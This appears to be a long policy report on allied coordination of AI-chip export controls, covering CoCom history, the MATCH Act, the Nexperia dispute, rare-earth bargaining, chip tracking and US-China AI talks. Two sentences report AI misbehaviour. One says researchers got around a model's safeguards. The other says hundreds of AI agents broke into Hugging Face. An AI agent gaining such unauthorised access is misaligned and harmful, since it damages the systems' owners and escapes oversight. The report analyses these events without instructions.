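An ally may be willing to copy an American export control but lack the legal authority to do so. Most allies built their export control systems around multilateral agreements on weapons of mass destruction, while the United States has added powers aimed at China's chip industry. CSIS compares the allied and American systems.

| Type of control | United States | Allies |
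|---|---|---|
| On listed goods | Covers advanced chips and chipmaking tools, with rules for China as a whole | Can add goods on their own; only Taiwan has anything like a China-wide rule for advanced chips |
| On named buyers | The Entity List includes Huawei and other Chinese chip firms | The EU has to use sanctions instead; Japan's list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
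| On how buyers use goods | Covers making advanced chips in China | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| On services | US citizens and firms need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| On goods made abroad | The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign goods made with US technology | No real equivalent |

Taiwan has since gone further than the table shows, adding Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

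The Foreign Direct Product Rule is the most powerful of these tools. It lets Washington claim authority over a machine that a foreign company built abroad because American technology went into it. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking equipment containing any American chip, and it counted any chip made with American machines as American. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world. Commerce exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea.

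Export controls can be easy to avoid if they don't cover production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries inside South Korea, which was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

Legal gaps only partly explain why allies lag behind. In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled goods outside the existing multilateral list, although *New Momentum, Old Problems* claims that they cannot. The Netherlands used an article of EU law that lets members act alone for public security, and Japan used a foreign trade act passed in 1949. CSIS concludes that allies' willingness to act and ability to enforce their controls matter as well as their legal powers.

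### CoCom, the Cold War precedent

The Western allies have run a similar coalition before. In 1949 the United States and several European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and soon from communist China as well. It eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, for a total of 17 members. CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members met in Paris, agreed unanimously on lists of goods to control and enforced the lists under their own laws. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item as an exception.

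Fear of the Soviet Union held CoCom together, and its members loosened the controls when that fear eased. After the Korean War ended, they shortened the lists of restricted goods at Britain's urging. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China, and most of the other members followed.

American leadership also helped keep allies aligned. The United States had paid for much of Western Europe's reconstruction and kept troops there. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents preferred granting waivers to punishing allies. The United States lost some of its authority in the 1970s, when its relations with Moscow improved and it requested more exceptions than any other member.

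Two disputes in the 1980s tested what American pressure could achieve. The first was over a pipeline carrying Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline, and in June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American designs. The allies had never agreed to these restrictions, and they noticed that Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981. Britain and France ordered firms on their territory to honour their contracts. Reagan dropped the measures in November 1982, and the pipeline went ahead.

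The other dispute was over a breach of rules that everyone had accepted. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quiet submarine propellers, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The exporters had told licensing officials that the machines were simpler models. After the sales became public in 1987, American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Congress later banned both suppliers from the US market for three years. Japan stiffened its penalties and hired more licensing staff. How much the machines helped the Soviet Union remains disputed, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

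American pressure got Japan to enforce a rule it had already agreed to, but failed when Washington tried to impose a new rule on several large allies at once. Two cases cannot establish a general pattern, but the contrast is relevant to today's disputes, which are mostly about new rules.

### The end of CoCom and the weaker body that followed

CoCom survived both quarrels but not the collapse of the Soviet Union. By the early 1990s its members wanted to trade with Russia and bring it into the Western order, and they closed CoCom in March 1994 before agreeing on a replacement. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996.

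Wassenaar has more members than CoCom had but much less power. Its members still agree on common lists, but each decides for itself what to license, so none can block another's sale. Adding an item to the lists requires consensus, which gives Russia, as a member, a veto. Additions are usually possible only once a year, and CSIS estimates that one can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Under its founding document, the arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a control aimed at China. Some members now coordinate informally without Russia, an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one".

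CoCom's history suggests that a coalition can survive serious quarrels if its members still see the same threat, and that a strict regime is hard to rebuild once its members have let it lapse. Two differences make the coalition behind today's chip controls harder to hold together. CoCom's members traded little with the Soviet Union, so restricting sales cost them little, but China is one of their largest trading partners. The Soviet Union also had few ways to retaliate, while China controls the supply of minerals that European and American factories need.

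In other respects today's task is easier. CoCom had to police thousands of products from many suppliers in 17 countries, while the most important chip controls depend on a few firms that governments can watch closely. A chipmaking machine that is the size of a bus and needs regular servicing by its manufacturer is also harder to smuggle than a computer. Today's coalition needs fewer members than CoCom did, but losing any one of them would do more harm.

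### The understanding of 2023

Under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China in 2019, before the United States had a coalition. After Washington issued sweeping controls in October 2022, it reached an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries announced their planned controls in March 2023. Japan's controls, on 23 types of chipmaking equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September.

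Chinese firms used the delay to stock up. A *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. When governments must each consult, legislate and give notice, there will usually be a delay like this, and buyers can anticipate it.

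The new Dutch and Japanese controls were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens would remain free to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Neither country would restrict named Chinese companies, as the US Entity List does, or specifically control goods for making chipmaking equipment in China. Both also kept more discretion over licences. American officials generally presume they will refuse applications to sell controlled chips to China, which makes a licence requirement close to a ban. Japan did not adopt that presumption.

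### The dispute over older machines

The main dispute since then has been over deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation of technology before extreme ultraviolet. The most capable DUV machines use immersion, which sharpens the pattern by placing a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. The Netherlands restricted the best of these in 2023 but left many others on sale. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They can use these machines to make AI chips by exposing each wafer several times.

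Machines already in China are harder to control than new sales. No government can take them back, but they need spare parts, software updates and visits from ASML's engineers, so withdrawing these services might reduce their output. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times expects the reverse, with a Chinese competitor taking over the unserviced machines, hiring ASML's local staff and learning from dismantling them. Nobody has tested either prediction on a large scale.

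The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would settle these questions by American law. Members of both parties introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2026. Its purpose is to make allied controls match American ones, and it proceeds in steps:

1. Washington negotiates with allies for 150 days under the Senate version, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. The House version allows 240 days.
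2. Officials decide whether each ally's controls are close enough to the American ones.
3. If an ally has not aligned, and officials certify under the Senate version that diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department must impose the controls on that ally's companies itself.

The House version, which passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 36 to 8, leaves officials little room to compromise. It bars them from using a waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a piece in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the measure.

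In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was one of the three bills awaiting passage with the annual defence bill. Eastland reports one late concession to the toolmakers. Earlier drafts would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, and the revised version would require it to get American permission. This may make little practical difference, because the Senate proposal that Zhang describes also required licences, with a policy of refusing them. If the bill kept the Senate's timetable and the president signed it at the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the full extension.

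The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill, as Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The EU supports the Netherlands. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, told American officials that allies must agree on controls together rather than have controls imposed on them. European ministers have discussed a joint response in case the bill passes, but have not said what it would be.

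### Nexperia and the price of taking sides

The Dutch had already learned how damaging it can be to get caught between the United States and China. Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. In September 2025 the United States announced that the list's restrictions would also apply to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, and a court then suspended its Chinese chief executive.

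The responsible minister denied acting on American orders and said he feared that Nexperia's management was moving technology and production out of Europe. *New Momentum, Old Problems* attributes the decision partly to American pressure. China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, which are most of its output, and the shortage shut Honda plants in Mexico. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a trade truce under which the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year. China began allowing the exports again, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

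Although none of this involved AI chips, it matters to the chip controls because China harmed a smaller ally and the carmakers that relied on it, while the United States and China negotiated the way out. A Dutch minister deciding whether to restrict more of ASML's sales has good reason to ask who would share the harm if China responded the same way again.

Washington has since offered allies a partnership to join, as well as pressing them to follow its export controls. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration by partner countries that they will cooperate on secure supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. The Netherlands joined in June 2026. Minerals from partner countries could in time make allies less afraid of Chinese retaliation, the problem that the Nexperia case exposed. But signing does not commit a country to American export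 controls, and five months after joining, the Dutch government was openly lobbying against the MATCH Act.

### Does pressure keep allies in line?

Supporters of pressuring allies to adopt controls by a deadline argue that voluntary alignment rewards waiting, because an ally's companies can profit while other countries restrict their own exports. A deadline would remove that reward. It would also protect firms in countries that have already imposed controls, because their competitors elsewhere would soon face the same rules.

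The record supports this view. American pressure preceded both the 2019 Dutch decision on extreme ultraviolet machines and the 2023 controls. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over two older ASML immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, and within a year the Netherlands was licensing both itself. The exemption that the Netherlands and Japan received in December 2024 gave them another reason to keep their controls. No member of the 2023 understanding has openly left it.

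It is less clear that coercion produced these results. In 2019 American officials showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment, so persuasion may have mattered as much as the threat. When the Netherlands took over licensing of the two older models, it aligned its rules with Washington's, which gave the United States the control it wanted but ended its direct say over each sale. Amuse on X draws on the same history to argue that existing powers work and that a rigid law would take away the president's room to bargain.

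Critics of the MATCH Act think that compelling allies will damage the cooperation the act is meant to secure. ASML could be unable to obey both the US and China, because Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A 150-day negotiation would be difficult even with a full staff, and *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the US export control bureau has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier deals and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

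Over a longer period, allies could try to escape American rules by using less American technology. European satellite makers tried this after the United States moved commercial satellites onto its munitions list in 1999. The company now called Thales Alenia Space developed a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and sold several to Chinese operators. It dropped the line around 2013, after some of the parts turned out to need American licences. Congress relaxed the satellite rules around the same time, partly because American manufacturers had lost business.

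The satellite case supports the critics' claim that export controls motivate foreign firms to avoid American technology, but also the supporters' claim that this is hard to do. A European firm designed a satellite to fall outside American law but struggled to do so completely, even though a satellite is much simpler than a lithography machine. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego and could not quickly move that work elsewhere. American leverage over the company is therefore likely to last for years, though using it heavily gives Europeans a reason to look for replacements for American technology.

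A more independent Europe would not necessarily sell more to China. Šefčovič says the EU shares the American aim of keeping advanced technology from misuse, and European governments have their own worries about China. They might keep strict controls but insist on writing the rules themselves. The greater danger to the coalition is that they would change the controls on their own schedule and Washington would have fewer ways to object.

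### Doubts about American protection and American models

CoCom's members accepted American leadership on trade partly because they relied on the United States for defence. That bargain looks less secure now. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that such threats make it politically harder for the Dutch to accept binding new controls, and that allies may also fear Washington will withhold weapons or intelligence if they refuse.

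These doubts could make allies either less or more willing to comply with export controls. A government that no longer expects American protection has less reason to give up business with China for the alliance, while one that still needs protection and fears losing it may comply more eagerly to keep Washington committed. The second response is more plausible in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than in Western Europe, because all three are close to China and have few alternatives to American support.

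In June 2026 the United States gave its allies a different reason for doubt. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off access to its two most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

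The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The order made no distinction between users in Beijing and users in Amsterdam. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to American organisations.

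The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesperson who said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete and preferred to secure access by contract, backed by credible threats over trade.

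In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes that middle powers use their combined control over ASML's machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment and other chokepoints to bargain for access to American models. The United States wants its allies to close these chokepoints to China, but the proposal would turn them into leverage against the United States. Dada does not suggest selling more to China, but a government that sees its chokepoint as leverage will want something in return each time Washington asks it to restrict a sale.

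European companies have been slower to change course than European politicians. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most still put performance and productivity ahead of independence from American suppliers. The EU depends on non-EU providers for more than 80% of its key digital products and services. The evidence that American pressure is driving allies away is still mostly speeches, plans and proposals, while the evidence that it brings them into line includes laws and cancelled sales. Pressure looks more effective in this comparison partly because a government can stop a sale in weeks but needs years to build an alternative supplier.

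An ally that resented the controls could weaken them without repealing them. It could approve more licences, assign fewer investigators to suspicious shipments or take longer to add new machines to its list, and its law would look the same from outside. Washington can threaten a government into passing a rule more easily than it can check how hard officials there try to enforce it.

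## How rivalry turns hardware controls into bargaining tools and objects of suspicion

A government can also weaken its own export controls by trading them away. When the target cannot retaliate, a control does little harm to the country imposing it beyond lost sales. Once the target can retaliate, keeping the control does that country more harm, and its government can get something in return for lifting it. American chip controls reached this point in 2025, when China began rationing minerals that American factories could not easily buy elsewhere. In the same year, Chinese officials began to treat American chips as possible spying devices, which makes it harder to use such chips to check compliance with an agreement between the two countries.

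### Chips for friends and chips for minerals

The first big reversal of 2025 concerned the AI Diffusion Rule and had little to do with Chinese pressure. The Biden administration issued the rule in January, a week before leaving office. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The other 120 or so, including Switzerland and India, faced a cap on the computing power they could import. The rule was meant to stop China from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in friendly hands.

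On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi state-backed company. Fixed ceilings would have left the administration with less to offer on such visits. Morrison Foerster explains that the remote-access rule of November 2026 brought back older licence requirements for some countries in the middle group. Washington is therefore sorting buyers by country again, but with a shorter list.

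China's leverage is clearer in the case of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay just inside the limits Washington set in October 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales and cost the company about $4.5 billion in inventory and orders it could no longer use. In the same fortnight China answered new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Within weeks, magnet shortages had forced some carmakers in the United States and Europe to stop production lines.

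In late May Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in early July after Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia said the US government had promised to license sales of its H20 chip to China after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American negotiators had used the H20 restriction in the talks.

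The US government also charged for permission to sell chips to China. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. A BIS rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, keep shipments to China below half their US sales volume, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

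Officials also had a security argument for these sales. They wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology instead of switching to Huawei's. That argument applied equally in April, when the government stopped H20 sales, and in July, when it allowed them. The main changes in between were the shortage of magnets and a lobbying campaign by Nvidia.

These chips may have become less useful to Washington as a bargaining tool over time, because China has shown little interest in buying them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October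 2026. If China does not want the older chips, Washington can win concessions only by offering newer ones, which the controls exist to withhold.

### The truce and its first anniversary

The ownership rule that threatened Nexperia, known as the Affiliates Rule, went through the same cycle of restriction and retaliation in six weeks. It covers any business at least half owned by listed companies, even if several of them split that share. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) attributes the rule to concern that a listed company could otherwise get restricted goods through an unlisted affiliate. The rule covers far more than AI chips, but chip controls that name particular buyers are weaker without it.

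On 9 October 2025, less than two weeks after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This claim closely resembled the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which Washington controls foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes part of the truce as an exchange in which the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its restrictions on rare earths.

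The two governments agreed in September 2026 to extend their truce by two months, and each changed its rules to match. The restrictions therefore did not return when the year-long suspension ended in November, but neither side gave them up.

| Measure | Introduced | First pause due to end | Current pause due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
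| China's additional rare-earth controls | October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The American extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolongs the suspension without changing the Affiliates Rule itself. As Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out, the requirements will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule and has left them for later rulemaking. A security measure has therefore been suspended for more than a year for reasons unrelated to whether listed companies are still buying through affiliates.

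The minerals ban shows how much bargaining power China has. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A short pause also suits a government that wants to keep its leverage, because it can threaten to resume the ban each time the pause is due to expire.

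But the truce did not stop Washington from tightening its controls. BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Yet on 24 November China extended its pause on the minerals ban. Beijing evidently valued the truce more than immediate retaliation, though that may change in January.

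The officials who negotiate over trade also shape the controls. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, although the Commerce Department normally handles export controls. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the trade talks with China. This arrangement could help him avoid giving away a control that matters for security, or it could make every control look negotiable to Beijing.

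Congress could remove some of the controls from the bargaining. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips and give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that this could make it harder for later administrations to loosen restrictions. As of mid-November, the Trump administration had worked with legislators on the details of the three chip bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A control written into law is harder to trade for minerals, or for something more valuable, such as Chinese consent to inspections.

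### Suspicion of the chips themselves

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track it or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence.

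Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would give someone remote access or control. A few days later, in an argument aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips contained no kill switches or spyware and never should, because hackers could exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and dropped after researchers found flaws in it.

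A supplier's denial cannot settle whether a chip has hidden features. The H20 has tens of billions of transistors and runs low-level software that only Nvidia can approve, so a customer has little chance of proving that nothing is hidden inside. The US government might also order Nvidia to add a feature later through an update. The fear has a precedent in the Swiss company Crypto AG, which for decades sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and rigged many of its products. The United States makes the same kind of argument about China to justify keeping Huawei out of its telephone networks.

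China also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm. That summer its officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which helped Chinese chipmakers. The summons is therefore weak evidence that the regulator believed its own allegation. But China's commercial motive also makes the objection harder to overcome, because even a perfect technical answer would not remove that motive.

### From locating a chip to licensing its use

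The proposal the Chinese regulator objected to was largely the Chip Security Act, which legislators from both parties introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. It would require exporters to check where their chips are and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted ways to check location: inspecting the facility, having the company attest to the location, or having the chip respond to a signal. The third is the hardest to evade and the most likely to alarm a foreign government.

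Nvidia's industry association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. He said they never put this in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Support for the bill grew that month because of Megaspeed, a Singaporean Nvidia customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

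As of early December, the act was still waiting for Congress to pass the annual defence bill. Nvidia's new requirement for overseas cloud firms already partly achieves the act's aim, since Eastland reports that Fleet Intelligence can track the location of processors for US government audits. The requirement is consistent with what Nvidia said in 2025, because software that a customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor, but it shows how quickly political pressure can change an American chip company's behaviour.

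Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to propose a law next year requiring each advanced processor to check that it has a valid licence before connecting. That would amount to the off-switch that China's regulator said it feared, so the current bill's limits can hardly reassure Beijing.

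### Denying chips and verifying agreements

These disputes expose a conflict between two uses of the same hardware. Suppose every AI chip could verifiably report its location. If the United States used the reports to deny chips to China, American officials would read them, and a Chinese company with smuggled chips would try to defeat them. If the two countries used the reports to verify an agreement, officials from both would read them, and China would want them to be accurate because they would show that it was complying. A feature built for denial is hard to convert to verification, because Chinese engineers would have spent years learning to block it and Chinese generals would know that it had revealed to a rival where their most valuable computers were.

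An off-switch is a harder case. The United States could promise to use it only against a proven violator, but in a crisis it would have a strong reason to disable Chinese computing whether or not China had broken the agreement. China would foresee this when deciding whether to install the chips. This is the commitment problem again, and it would exist even if the switch worked perfectly and could not be hacked.

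Denying exports also removes the hardware that verification might rely on. When American companies cannot sell to China, Chinese firms use smuggled chips, which their owners hide, or domestic ones, which Washington does not control. An American reporting feature then covers a shrinking share of Chinese computing.

Supporters of denial reasonably reply that smuggling is happening now and no treaty exists, so it would make little sense to give up a working control to preserve the possibility of an agreement that may never come. A chip shortage might even make China more willing to negotiate. The disagreement is mostly about how likely an agreement is, and whether officials could turn a system built for denial into one that both sides trust.

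One reply is that devices for verifying an agreement need not share a design with those for enforcing export controls. American and Chinese engineers could examine a verification device together, take apart random samples, and make sure that neither government could send the device secret commands. Harack and colleagues propose putting separate checking equipment in data centres, which would make this easier because neither country would have to open up its most advanced processors. Export controls could continue alongside such a scheme.

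Britain tried a limited version of joint auditing with Huawei. In 2010 the company opened a centre in Banbury where British staff with security clearances examined its telecoms equipment and source code. They found serious flaws, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. The staff also struggled to confirm that the equipment ran the code they had read. Even so, in January 2020 the government decided it could manage the risk and gave Huawei a limited role in Britain's 5G networks.

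In May 2020 the United States barred Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around components whose security the agency could not vouch for. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year, partly because of pressure from Washington and Conservative members of parliament. The case suggests that restricting a rival's chips and auditing its hardware are hard to keep separate, because the auditors had spent a decade learning how Huawei's products worked and the export control changed those products. A treaty that relied on audited hardware would need a guaranteed supply of the same components, even while the parties restricted each other's access to chips.

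### A dialogue and a channel for accidents

The United States and China have not publicly discussed anything as demanding as joint hardware. In September 2026 they agreed to talk about AI risks and to tell each other about serious incidents. Trade negotiators settled the terms in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. They also held a first session of the dialogue, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

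*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes two commitments. One is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The other is a separate communication channel for incidents. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same two commitments but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

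The governments did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would trigger the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Agents had gained such access that year, when nearly 700 of them, built on OpenAI's models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

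Triolo said a channel like this would work only if each government first required its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

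Sisson's distinction points to the channel's hardest problem, which is getting the other side to believe the caller. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could call to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. To be believed, the caller would have to hand over technical records, which could reveal how the agent worked or which weaknesses it had exploited. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Secrecy also gives each side a reason to report late or leave things out.

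The Chinese ministry puts the AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, which could also affect how long the dialogue lasts. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about new American trade restrictions in a call with Bessent on 6 November. The arrangement gives AI the attention of two officials who speak often and have access to their leaders, but a collapse of the trade truce could also end the AI talks.

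Earlier channels between the United States and China have not survived serious quarrels well. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though such channels exist for incidents of that kind. The two sides did not agree to restore the military talks until November 2023. They held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round before President Biden left office.

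### An unwritten understanding about military decisions

The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 produced a further understanding, though only one side has described it in any detail. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said competition over AI would not affect this. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

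The summit did produce written commitments, so leaving the new understanding out of them was a choice. The day before Bessent spoke, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin joined a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Biden and Xi had also agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. The new understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it rests on one official's interview.

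It also does not define "major" or "involved". A drone strike on a single vehicle might not count as major, and an officer who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's military wants AI partly to decide faster than its opponents, which would leave less time for human judgment. Nobody outside either military could tell whether that military was keeping to the understanding.

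### What each side thinks the talks are worth

Bessent has presented the talks as a way for competitors to manage risk. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would not always align. Trump has limited how far the talks can go. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, and VOA reports that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

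China attaches more diplomatic importance to the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the talks to a stable relationship based on mutual respect and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. For Beijing, the talks confirm that China is an equal whose consent matters. This gives it a reason to continue them even if they produce little, but also to suspend them when it feels Washington has not treated it as an equal.

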